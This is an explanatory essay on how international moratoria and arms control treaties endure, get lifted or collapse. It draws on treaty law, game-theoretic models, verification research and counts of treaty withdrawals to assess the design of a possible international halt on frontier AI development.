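# How international moratoria and arms control treaties last or end, and what this implies for a halt on AI development

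## What it means for an international ban to last, be lifted or collapse

A moratorium is a ban intended to be temporary or left open to review. Governments have agreed to moratoria on commercial whaling, observed them on nuclear test explosions, banned mining in Antarctica, and accepted limits on missiles and missile defences in arms control treaties. Some of these restraints have lasted for decades. Governments lifted others by agreement, and a few ended because a major party left. This record bears on the idea of an AI halt, an international agreement that would stop or cap the development of the most capable AI systems.

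No international agreement to halt AI development exists, but researchers have drafted some. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is an early example. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a longer draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group, is meant to hold off AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In July 2026, senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed a statement asking for government help in building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then ranked possible international agreements by difficulty, with a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses as the most feasible and a general "pause" as the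 hardest, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026).

An AI halt raises two worries. One is that the parties could never lift it, even after the danger had passed, because somebody would always gain from keeping it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects that some actors might spend resources on preserving the halt even when safe and beneficial development had become possible. The other worry is that the halt would collapse while the danger remained. Scher and colleagues concede that this could happen to their own draft agreement, and name as threats countries outside the agreement and secret projects run by states inside it.

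A halt that is hard to lift can still collapse, because the rules for lifting a halt usually differ from the rules for leaving it. Suppose twenty states adopt a halt that they can loosen only by unanimous consent, but that any of them can leave on three months' notice. Safety research succeeds, and nineteen want to loosen the limits. The twentieth, which is behind in AI and prefers the current limits, refuses. The leading state then gives notice, its rivals follow, and the halt ends without any of the safeguards that a negotiated loosening could have included. A treaty that could be loosened by majority vote and gave no right to leave would carry quite different risks.

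The historical record can help us judge whether the parties could lift an AI halt once they no longer needed it, and whether it would hold until then. The first question matters only to people who want the halt to end some day. Most drafts treat the halt as temporary, but the US bill described in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) would ban superintelligence permanently.

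### An AI halt as a cap on computing power

A halt is easiest to picture as a cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs alone. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so some existing models already exceed the limit. Inspectors could check compliance because training at that scale takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. A cap alone would not stop AI from improving, because algorithms also get better. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² FLOP could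 match what 10²⁴ achieves now, so their draft also restricts some AI research. The parties can loosen a cap just by raising the number, and Finke points out that a high enough number amounts to ending the agreement.

### Treaties, decisions under treaties, and voluntary moratoria

How a ban can end depends partly on its legal form. The main source of law here is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in 1980 and has 119 parties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, whatever its title.

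Some treaties set up a body that can adopt further rules. The whaling moratorium is one such rule, and the FLOP limits in an AI halt could be too. Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the thresholds later, under an executive council that starts with the United States and China as its only members. The body can end a rule with a new decision while the treaty stays in place. A state that dislikes a rule has fewer options, because under Article 44 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* a right to withdraw applies only to the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise.

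In a voluntary moratorium, a state announces that it will refrain from an activity, often for as long as others do the same. Several pauses in nuclear testing began this way. Kartchner and Pitman, writing after the US Senate had rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests, traced American interest in non-binding measures to stalled negotiations, long delays in bringing signed treaties into force, and a desire for flexibility. That flexibility also makes a moratorium easier to end, because a government that never signed anything usually has no notice to give and no vote to win before it resumes.

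### How a restraint ends

Some agreements contain their own end date. New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term that could be extended by up to five years. The parties used the extension, and the treaty has now expired. A fixed term guarantees that a ban can end, but the term runs out whether or not the treaty has done its work.

The parties can also jointly lift a ban before any such date, or loosen it in steps. Sometimes they replace it with a new treaty. Under Article 59 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty terminates when all its parties conclude a later one on the same subject, if they intend the later treaty to govern that subject or if the two are too incompatible to apply at the same time.

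One state can withdraw from a treaty on its own. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, explains that one departure ends a treaty between two states, whereas a treaty among many normally continues for the rest. An AI halt that continued in this way might achieve little if the state that left was a leader in the field. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

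A state leaving a treaty must usually give notice, and it remains bound by the treaty until the notice period ends. It also remains answerable for earlier breaches, which, as Helfer observes, discourages states from quitting and immediately doing what the treaty forbids. A state can change its mind during the notice period, as North Korea did in 1993 after announcing that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons.

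A state that suspends its obligations under a treaty stops performing them but stays a party. The Vienna Convention permits suspension if the treaty allows it, if the parties consent, or on a recognized ground such as another party's breach. During the suspension, the parties must not obstruct a return to normal operation. Before New START expired, Russia announced that it was suspending its participation, alleging American non-compliance.

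Finally, states may just stop observing a ban. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, includes such informal endings alongside the formal ones. A state may stop taking part in the treaty's activities, or the parties may let the treaty fall into disuse while it formally remains in force. States can also violate a ban in secret, which a treaty's list of members doesn't show. No state has ever withdrawn from the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, yet Finke notes that Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a violation.

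An international ban collapses when parties withdraw from it, suspend their participation or disregard it while its purpose is still unmet. A large treaty has not collapsed if one minor party leaves and everyone else carries on.

### What the law provides when a treaty is silent

Negotiators may write almost any exit rule into a treaty, and the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* supplies default rules where they write none. The United States has not ratified the Convention but recognizes its legal standing, according to an encyclopedia article on it. Four of the Convention's articles matter most for an AI halt.

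Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can end or leave a treaty as its terms allow, or at any time if all the parties consent. The parties to an AI halt could therefore always lift it legally if they all agreed. But if the treaty included no procedure for lifting the halt, any one party could veto doing so.

Under Article 56, a state may withdraw from a treaty that has no clause on ending or leaving it only if the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. The state must then give at least twelve months' notice. This wording was a compromise. Helfer recounts that Humphrey Waldock, one of the lawyers who prepared the Convention, proposed one list of treaties that states could leave, including alliances and trade agreements, and another of treaties that would continue indefinitely, including disarmament treaties.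 The Convention left out the lists, but Waldock's reasoning suggests that an AI halt without an exit clause would be hard to leave lawfully.

States have not always followed this rule. North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Secretary-General and the UN Human Rights Committee both rejected the attempt, and North Korea appears to have accepted this, since it submitted an overdue report under the treaty in 2000. Other states have left international organizations whose founding treaties gave them no right to do so, and most later returned.

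Article 60 deals with material breach, which means unlawfully repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. If a treaty has two parties, the injured party may terminate or suspend it. If it has more, the others may do so by unanimous agreement, and a specially affected state may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes the position of every other party, each of them may suspend it for itself. Arms limits fit that description well, and an AI halt probably would too. A single proven training run far above the cap could therefore give every other party a lawful reason to stop complying.

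Article 62 covers fundamental changes of circumstances, and its drafters deliberately made it narrow. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach. Finke suggests that an AI halt might meet the test if a country outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than its members had. This is doubtful because drafters of AI halts already discuss that possibility, so it would be hard for a party to call it unforeseen.

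None of these rules physically prevents a state from leaving. According to Helfer, a state that leaves improperly remains a party and may be in breach. Finke assumes that the parties could not shut down each other's AI projects, and considers damage to a state's reputation the main reason for it to comply.

### The extraordinary-events clause

Arms control treaties usually set their own rules for withdrawal rather than relying on the default ones. Many contain a standard clause, an early version of which appears in the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each party may withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country" (National Archives). The same article gives the treaty unlimited duration, which means only that it has no end date. The Anti-Ballistic Missile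 (ABM) Treaty of 1972 also combined unlimited duration with this kind of withdrawal clause, according to a US Justice Department memorandum (2009).

The word "decides" makes the withdrawing state the only judge of whether extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger, and the treaty appoints nobody to check. Lawyers have still looked for limits. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005) call the right to withdraw from the NPT qualified, because a state must first reach the required decision. The law journal note *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* quotes a Professor Schwelb, who accepted that each state interprets the clause for itself but insisted that it decide in good faith. Good faith is a real legal standard, but without a judge to apply it, the other parties can do little more than protest.

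A state leaving the NPT must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice and state the events it considers grounds for leaving. The comprehensive test-ban treaty of 1996 has a similar procedure with six months' notice, according to FAS's *ARTICLE IX*. Most treaties with exit clauses don't require a reason, so arms control agreements are unusual in making a departing state justify its decision publicly.

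North Korea left the NPT in 2003. According to the research institute SIPRI, this was the first time a state used a withdrawal clause to leave a modern multilateral arms control agreement. Many governments still do not recognize the withdrawal, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 anyway. The United States has also used withdrawal clauses, to leave the ABM Treaty and later the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

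Removing the withdrawal clause from an AI halt might not make it more durable. Helfer writes that when treaties are too easy to leave, states leave when it suits them, and their partners, expecting this, put less effort into complying. If leaving is too hard, states may refuse to join, or they may join and then violate the treaty when complying becomes more burdensome.

### What counts as evidence

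Several kinds of evidence bear on the two questions, and each has a weakness. Theory can explain why a state would keep or abandon a limit, but the explanation depends on assumptions about that state's interests. Counts of withdrawals cover many treaties, but most of these concern matters far less dangerous than nuclear weapons or advanced AI. Experiments can isolate a single cause, such as the framing of a withdrawal, though their participants are not governments. Case histories have detail that the other methods lack, but there are few of them.

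Helfer reports that withdrawal from treaties is infrequent but a regular part of treaty practice, based on data from the treaty offices of international organizations. People in this field had believed it was extremely rare because they relied on a handful of prominent cases.

A single case is also hard to interpret. A ban may last because it was well designed, or because hardly anyone wanted to do what it forbade. The effect of exit clauses is hard to judge for a similar reason. States that expect trouble have reason to insist on an easy exit, so a treaty that allows one may end early because of the trouble rather than the clause.

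The record on lifting bans is even thinner. Finke examined the ending rules of eight sets of agreements, including the NPT, the Paris Agreement on climate change and the ozone treaties. None had specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their rules mainly cover states that want to leave before the goal has been met.

Differences in speed complicate comparisons between past treaties and a halt on AI development. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years' notice of termination. The fastest frontier AI data centre build that Finke cites took around four months.

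## Theory: why states keep or leave agreed limits

No court or police force can make a government obey an arms treaty, so a limit lasts as long as each party would rather keep it than break it. Political scientists often study that choice with a game called the prisoner's dilemma, in which two states each decide whether to observe a limit. If both observe it, each gets a payoff R, and if both break it, each gets a smaller payoff P. If only one breaks it, that state gets T, which is larger than R, and the other gets the smallest payoff of all. In a single round, each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both end up with P although both would have preferred R. Arms limits run for many rounds, so a state that cheats risks losing the benefits of later cooperation.

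### When mutual restraint holds

Suppose each state complies until it discovers that the other has cheated, and then stops complying for good. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy. Let d be the weight a state gives to the next round relative to the present one, so a payoff two rounds away counts d² times as much as the same payoff now. Let k be the number of rounds it takes the other side to discover the cheating and respond.

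A state that always complies receives R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats receives T for k rounds and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ]/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The table works this out for R = 3 and P = 1.

| Payoff from cheating alone (T) | Rounds before a response (k) | Smallest d that sustains restraint | Expected number of rounds at that d |
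|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.79 | about 5 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.89 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.96 | about 27 |

In the last column, d is the chance that another round will follow, as in the textbook chapter *Repeated Games*. By that definition, a government that expects the treaty to end within two years has a low d, however patient its diplomats are.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derives the same condition for continuous time and notes that states would gain nothing from cheating if it could be detected and answered instantly. He also shows that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce. If restraint is worth 4 to one party and 2 to the other, with T = 5, P = 1 and k = 1, the first party needs a d of at least 0.25, while the second needs at least 0.75. The agreement's durability therefore depends on the party that values it less. In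 an AI halt, that could be the leading state, which gives up the most, or a rival that would be stuck in second place.

Patience can also delay cooperation. In Fearon's model, two states hold out for their preferred version of an agreement before they start cooperating, and halving the rate at which they discount the future doubles the expected delay. States have more reason to keep bargaining when the terms will apply for decades. Fearon notes that such bargaining can start again when circumstances change, so the parties to an AI halt might face the same delay when they negotiate how far to loosen it.

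His argument also implies that existing treaties are mostly ones whose enforcement problems looked manageable, because governments have little reason to negotiate seriously over a limit they expect to be unenforceable. A halt that governments drew up in a hurry, for instance after an AI disaster, might have enforcement problems that are harder to manage.

k includes the time governments take to act on a violation, as well as the time satellites and inspectors take to detect it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a US research group that is sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Russia began testing missiles that the United States considered a violation of the INF Treaty as early as 2008, and the United States left the treaty in 2019, as Rodgers and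 Williams recount in *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023). With one round per year and the payoffs in the first row of the table, an eleven-year lag would raise the required d from 0.50 to about 0.94.

### When one breakout ends the game

The argument depends on the cheat being punished with P in later rounds. A breakout that gives the cheat a lasting, decisive advantage removes that punishment. If the winner instead receives W in every later round, the cheat's average payoff lies between T and W. When both are larger than R, no value of d makes restraint worthwhile. If W is also larger than T, patience makes cheating more attractive, because a patient state cares more about the long period of dominance.

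A breakout may also fail. Suppose it succeeds before the others respond with probability q, with R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and k = 1 as before, and W = 5. Restraint then requires d to be at least 0.5/(1 − q). This threshold is about 0.63 at q = 0.2 and about 0.83 at q = 0.4. When q reaches 0.5, the threshold reaches 1 and restraint fails at any realistic level of patience.

The original condition covers only the cheat's temptation and leaves out the payoff to the cheated party. That payoff matters a great deal here, because a state that fears losing to a decisive breakout has a reason to break out first, even if it would have been happy for the halt to continue.

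How far this applies to AI depends on whether the first state to build a much more capable system would gain a lasting advantage, and whether it could control the system. Both points are disputed. A government that expected to lose control would put W very low, perhaps below P, and would have little reason to race. Two governments could therefore view the same halt differently, and the one more confident about control would have more reason to break it.

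Verification can still help if a breakout takes time, because inspectors only need to catch a violation early enough for the other parties to respond before the violator finishes. Finke's example of a frontier data centre built in around four months suggests how short that period could be, and a state that already had the chips and buildings for permitted work might need less time.

### What a notice period removes

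With a notice period, a lawful exit no longer surprises the other parties. Suppose they need m rounds to respond to a departure, and the leaving state must give n rounds' notice. During those n rounds it still complies and receives R. Afterwards it has a head start of m − n rounds, so the condition for restraint is the same as before with m − n in place of k. If the notice is at least as long as the response time, the leaving state goes straight from R to P and never receives T. It would then give notice only if the agreement had become worse for it than having no agreement.

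If rivals need nine months to restart their AI projects, a state that gives three months' notice before leaving a halt gets a six-month head start, while one that gives twelve months' notice gets none. This assumes that rivals start preparing when they receive the notice, so a halt that banned all preparation until the last day of the notice period would lose much of the benefit of notice.

Treaty drafters seem to follow this logic. *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (Helfer 2019) reports a finding by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos that treaties are more likely to have longer notice periods when their parties are tempted to cheat. Long notice periods don't appear to deter states from signing. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger 2020) examines 619 environmental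 agreements, mainly over the years 2004 to 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. States also favoured the types of withdrawal clause that they had signed before. The study measures willingness to sign, so it doesn't show whether long notice keeps states from leaving.

A notice period cannot stop secret preparation. A state can finish a hidden data centre before it announces that it is leaving, or it can skip the announcement. Some preparation would also be legal. Under a cap on training runs, a state might stockpile chips for permitted uses, train engineers and plan the run it would start the day its obligations ended. The n in the calculation protects the other states only to the extent that the leaving state starts from the same position as they do.

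A notice period also gives states time to bargain. Helfer (2005) explains in *Exiting Treaties* that a state can announce its departure, demand better terms, and stay if it gets them. Such bargaining could preserve an AI halt whose limits had become outdated, but it could also let a powerful member extract concessions by threatening to leave every few years.

### Helfer's trade-off between easy and hard exit

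Negotiators choose exit rules before they know how the treaty will turn out. Helfer argues that an easy exit protects states if it turns out badly, so more states will ratify, and they may accept deeper commitments than they would if they could never leave. But once the treaty is in force, the same clause makes each promise less reliable.

An invented example shows why one clause cannot serve both purposes equally well. A state thinks it has a 70% chance of gaining 3 from a treaty and a 30% chance of losing 10. If it could never leave, it would expect to lose 0.9 and would refuse to join. If it can leave when things go badly, it expects to gain 2.1, so it joins. Its partner must then decide whether to spend 2.5 on adapting to the treaty, which will earn it 3 if the first state stays. There is a 70% chance of that, so the expected return is 2.1 and the partner doesn't spend the money. In an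 AI halt, the money might go towards converting data centres to other work or building a verification system.

Legal scholars disagree about how freely states should be able to leave a treaty. John Setear, who studied the ozone treaties, concluded that barring exit outright is presumably best, because it commits the parties to cooperate indefinitely. Helfer replies that Setear considers only a treaty that every relevant state has already joined, and overlooks states still deciding whether to ratify.

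The right balance also depends on whether a treaty benefits only its members. A country that leaves a trade agreement loses its partners' low tariffs, which keeps members in even when leaving is easy. A country that leaves an environmental treaty still benefits from the cleaner air. Helfer calls the second kind public goods treaties. An AI halt would be one of them, since a state that left would still be safer for as long as the others held back, and would also profit from its own AI industry.

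Helfer describes several remedies. Drafters can delay a treaty's entry into force until enough important states have ratified it, and can make it end automatically if withdrawals bring membership below a set level. Where only a few states matter, drafters can require all of them to ratify and rule out withdrawal. The five states around the Caspian Sea did this in their 2003 convention on its marine environment, removing a withdrawal clause from an early draft. This approach might suit an AI halt because few states can currently train the most capable AI models, but those states would be giving up far more than the Caspian states did.

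### Coe and Vaynman on transparency and security

Better monitoring lowers k, but states often refuse it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states refuse because inspectors see more than what they came to inspect. A visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

In this model, one state can arm and another can monitor it. The monitoring state rewards restraint with better terms on whatever the two are disputing, and can respond to cheating with war, sanctions or its own arms build-up. Each secret attempt to arm has a chance λ of succeeding in a given period. If it fails, the monitoring state detects it with probability τ. The arming state therefore loses its reward with probability λ + τ(1 − λ), which is 0.55 if λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.5. It complies if the expected loss of the reward is at least as large as its expected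 gain from the new weapons, after paying for the attempt.

Transparency (τ) must therefore be higher when a state can arm quickly or when the new weapons would shift power a lot. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. There is also a maximum, the security requirement, above which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal can work.

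One of their results seems to contradict the argument about decisive breakouts. If monitoring reveals cheating and nothing else of military value, a deal is always possible, even if one side could gain a decisive capability quickly and the other would respond slowly. With perfect monitoring, the victim learns of a breakout at once and responds as fast as it would have without a deal, so the deal leaves neither side worse off militarily and saves both the cost of arming.

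That result depends on the victim keeping its ability to respond. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both sides can arm. But an AI halt might weaken the parties' ability to restart, as research teams break up and chip factories switch to other products. A party weakened in this way would respond to a violation more slowly than if it had never joined. Preserving some idle capacity would help, though it would also make a breakout faster.

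The model also treats arming as a pure cost, so a deal always saves money that the parties can share. But advanced AI would be useful for far more than weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states want to limit costly military competition over a technology without giving up its civilian uses. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a complete ban on motor vehicles between the world wars, which would have made limits on mechanized armies easy to check. No government would have agreed to it if civilian vehicles were worth too much to the economy. They acknowledge that their model leaves such cases out. A compute cap low enough to be easy to verify could likewise rule out too many civilian uses for states to accept it.

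The evidence comes from three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and which spies could see in the shipyards. They did not agree to limit air and land forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In Iraq in the 1990s, the office responsible for hiding weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have helped his enemies overthrow him. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that satellites could count.

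Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of all global military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The evidence for the trade-off comes from the documents, in which British, Iraqi, American and Soviet officials worried about this problem. Vaynman has since added domestic politics to the explanation. Her book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that uncertainty from events such as leadership transitions can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network (2026).

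The theory suggests that the prospects for limits on AI depend on what is limited. Large data centres are few and hard to disguise, like the reactors and enrichment plants that Coe and Vaynman regard as comparatively easy to monitor. Telling a forbidden training run from permitted work would require more intrusive inspection, because the same machines may hold commercial secrets and military software. Limits on research would be even harder to check, because a small team can work almost anywhere.

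The required τ would also rise during the halt. As algorithms improve, a violation that once required a conspicuous data centre will eventually be possible in an ordinary one. An inspection system that satisfied everyone in the first year might be inadequate by the fifth, and the parties would have to agree to more intrusive inspections to keep the halt as safe as it was.

Coe and Vaynman suggest ways to reduce the trade-off. A neutral inspectorate could report only whether a state is complying, although the United States reportedly penetrated the UN inspectorate in Iraq. Instruments that reveal less can also help. For the INF Treaty, American negotiators devised a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. A similar device for AI would have to confirm that a chip was not contributing to a forbidden training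 run without revealing what it was computing.

### Do flexible agreements last longer?

Rodgers and Williams describe a trade-off modeled on Coe and Vaynman's. States want arms agreements to be hard to reverse, but they also want to be able to respond if the world becomes more dangerous. Rodgers and Williams conclude from six short case studies that more flexible agreements last longer. If they are right, flexibility would help the designers of an AI halt both to persuade states to sign and to keep them in the agreement.

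| Agreement | Flexibility | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Withdrawal clause, no verification | Still in force, despite a secret Soviet programme |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Withdrawal clause, no end date, intrusive inspections | US withdrawal in 2019 |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives (1991), parallel US and Soviet cuts in short-range weapons | No legal obligation, no verification | Decades of observance, then doubts about Russia |
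| US-Russian agreement on disposing of surplus plutonium | Disposal methods meant to be hard to undo | Russian suspension |
| New START (2010) | Withdrawal clause, ten-year term | Russian suspension in 2023, then expiry |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Iran kept some uranium enrichment | US withdrawal in 2018 |

The cases give this conclusion little support. Rodgers and Williams picked them for variety and call the exercise a "first cut". They do not score the agreements for flexibility, so readers cannot check whether the more flexible ones lasted longer. The Biological Weapons Convention and the INF Treaty have the same standard withdrawal clause, yet only the convention is still in force. The INF Treaty, which Rodgers and Williams describe as seemingly highly irreversible, lasted about twice as long as New START, which had a built-in end date. By their own account, only the Biological Weapons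 Convention was still working relatively well in 2023, and its form had allowed a major party to violate it for years.

Their article contains a better explanation of why some of the limits have lasted. The United States had little political interest in a large biological weapons programme, so it had little reason to leave the Biological Weapons Convention. The arms control specialist Pavel Podvig told them that limits on making plutonium for weapons have held because the countries concerned don't need any more. If that is right, these cases are discouraging for an AI halt, because demand for more capable AI is strong.

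Rodgers and Williams show that the option to leave helps treaties win domestic approval, a narrower claim that is easier to accept. During the INF negotiations, for example, Senator Sam Nunn urged President Reagan to insist on a withdrawal clause. This fits the first half of Helfer's trade-off, that flexibility helps get states to join, but does not show whether flexibility keeps them in.

### Lock-in by a supermajority rule

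Voting rules can also make a ban last too long, by keeping it in place after most members want it lifted. Suppose a body has 100 members, all voting, and needs three-quarters of the votes either to impose a ban or to lift it. Once 75 members have voted for the ban, any 26 can keep it, because lifting it also takes 75 votes. If the ban did not already exist, even 74 supporters would be too few to impose it. When support is between 26 and 74 members, whether there is a ban therefore depends on what the body decided in the past. The International Whaling Commission has a three-quarters rule of this kind.

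Whether a minority can block the lifting of a ban depends on who belongs to the treaty. Suppose lifting the ban takes a three-quarters vote and 26 of 100 members want to keep it. Four new members who want to lift it are enough to break the block, because 78 of 104 is exactly three-quarters. If only 20 of the original 100 wanted to keep the ban, they could restore the block by recruiting seven allies. Both sides therefore have a reason to bring in countries with no stake in the activity, and the drafters of an AI halt would need to decide early who may join and vote.

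A three-quarters rule also slows partial changes. If members are ranked from most to least cautious by the highest cap on training runs each would accept, a proposal to raise the cap needs the consent of the 26th most cautious member. The cap can rise only as fast as that member's confidence, even if most of the others would accept a far higher one.

In *Symmetric Entrenchment*, Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) defend requiring the same supermajority to pass a measure and to repeal it in national legislatures. They argue that a measure that must win a supermajority is likely to be better, which compensates for the risk of making it hard to repeal. This argument is reasonable for rules that should stay the same for generations, but weaker for a moratorium, whose purpose depends on conditions that its supporters expect to change. Seventy-five votes may be good evidence that a danger exists today,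 but they are little evidence of whether it will still exist in fifteen years.

A fixed term reverses the lock-in. If a ban among 100 members expires after ten years unless three-quarters vote to renew it, any 26 members can end it, including members who just want to race. Drafters could instead require a supermajority to adopt the ban and a simple majority to loosen it, so that keeping it in place would take 50 members. Each rule gives some group the power to make one kind of mistake, so the choice depends on whether ending the ban too early is worse than keeping it too long.

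If 26 of a treaty's 100 members block every vote to lift the halt, it may still end, because a withdrawal clause lets each of the other 74 leave.

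## Counts of treaty exits and what they show

A withdrawal clause endangers an AI halt only if governments use it. In 2005, Helfer made the first systematic count of how often they do. From 1945 to 2004, states withdrew from multilateral treaties (those with more than two parties) 1,547 times and ratified them 32,021 times, or about 21 ratifications for every withdrawal. From 1975 onwards, states left multilateral treaties about once every ten days.

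The true number of attempts to leave is higher. Helfer excluded notices that states retracted before they took effect, such as North Korea's 1993 notice under the NPT, and treaty registries don't record threats to leave. He also left out bilateral treaties, which states end much more often but which the UN records less completely.

Exits became more frequent over the decades, but so did ratifications. In ten of the twelve five-year periods, exits came to between 0.5% and 1.3% of all ratifications registered since 1945. At 1% per five years, a member has about a 0.2% chance of leaving in a given year. If an AI halt had twenty members, each running that risk independently, the chance of losing at least one within ten years would be about one in three. The chance of losing at least one of its three most important members over the same period would be about 6%. These estimates assume that members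 would leave an AI halt at the same rate as an average treaty, which is doubtful.

### The effect of a treaty's age

Of the 5,416 multilateral treaties that Helfer examined, 191 (3.5%) had lost at least one member by the end of 2004. This figure is misleadingly low because it combines treaties that were nearly sixty years old with others that were only months old. Of the 265 treaties from 1945 to 1949, 37 (14%) had lost at least one member, compared with only one treaty from 2000 to 2004.

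Some of this difference arises because older treaties have had more time to lose a member. If every treaty had the same chance of a first exit each year, that chance would have to be around 0.26% for 14% of the oldest group to lose a member in about 57 years. The average treaty in the sample was roughly half as old, so about 7% of all the treaties should have lost a member. The actual share was half that. Either the risk rises as a treaty gets older, or the treaties of the late 1940s were unusually prone to exits. Helfer suggests that states use exit to get rid of outdated agreements, and that treaties may have an average "shelf life".

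The 1997 landmine convention shows how an early count of exits can mislead. It was one of the treaties that no member had left by 2004, and none left for another two decades, but then five gave notice of withdrawal within two months.

### Most exits concern minor treaties

Many of the exits in these counts are routine. In 2003, Australia's foreign ministry proposed leaving three international labour conventions because they no longer served any purpose. A state that ratifies a revised International Labour Organization (ILO) convention can also leave the old one automatically. Helfer's total counts each of these exits the same as a withdrawal from the NPT.

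In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) tried to separate contentious exits from cooperative ones. He collected 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010, along with 1,430 withdrawals. In 572 of these withdrawals, one state left without coordinating with the others, which remained bound. That is about one for every 130 ratifications, a much lower rate than Helfer's, partly because Schmidt's definition is narrower and partly because he found more than twice as many ratifications.

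Even these cases include some trivial ones, and very few resemble the end of an arms agreement. Schmidt's main analysis used the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, and he classified only nine of them as exits from security treaties. Any average over such data mostly describes economic and human rights agreements.

### How common exit clauses are

Helfer reports that Koremenos and Nau found exit clauses in 60% of a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty series, most of which were bilateral. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Security agreements cover much besides arms control, so this is consistent with wide use of the extraordinary-events clause in arms control treaties. An earlier survey of treaties registered between 1967 and 1971 found exit clauses in nearly 90%.

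Besides exit clauses, states can limit a commitment with an end date or with escape clauses, which let them suspend their obligations for a time. In a related sample, *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* (Koremenos, 2016) found withdrawal clauses in 70% of agreements and escape clauses in 19%. Many agreements also had a limited duration, and only 13, around 6%, had none of the three. An AI halt with no end date that its members could neither leave nor suspend would therefore be a rare kind of agreement.

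When a treaty allows exit, it most often requires twelve or six months' notice. Some treaties also set a waiting period after they start, during which nobody may leave. According to Helfer, Koremenos and Nau found longer waiting periods in treaties that address what they call a commitment problem, where a government wants to bind itself or its successors to a policy that they will later be tempted to abandon. This could apply to an AI halt agreed shortly after an accident, when support is strong but may soon fade. A five-year waiting period would prevent exit until after at least one election in most democracies, though it might also deter governments that would otherwise have joined.

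### Do agreements last longer when they are hard to approve?

The United States makes binding international agreements in two main ways. A treaty, in the sense of American law, needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. An executive agreement needs either a simple majority in both houses of Congress, often given in advance through a general law, or no vote at all. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* compares how long the two kinds last.

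Nyarko's data cover 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012, of which 5% were treaties. The State Department publishes a list of the agreements in force each year, and he counted an agreement as ended when it was removed from the list. About 20% of the agreements ended, after 7.3 years on average. That average is a poor guide to how long agreements last, because the rest were still in force when the data ended.

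Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, gets around this problem. It estimates the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agreement still in force will end in the next short interval. The model is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that can change with the agreement's age, x stands for characteristics such as whether the agreement is a treaty, and β measures their effect. An agreement that is still in force when the data stop counts as having survived at least that long.

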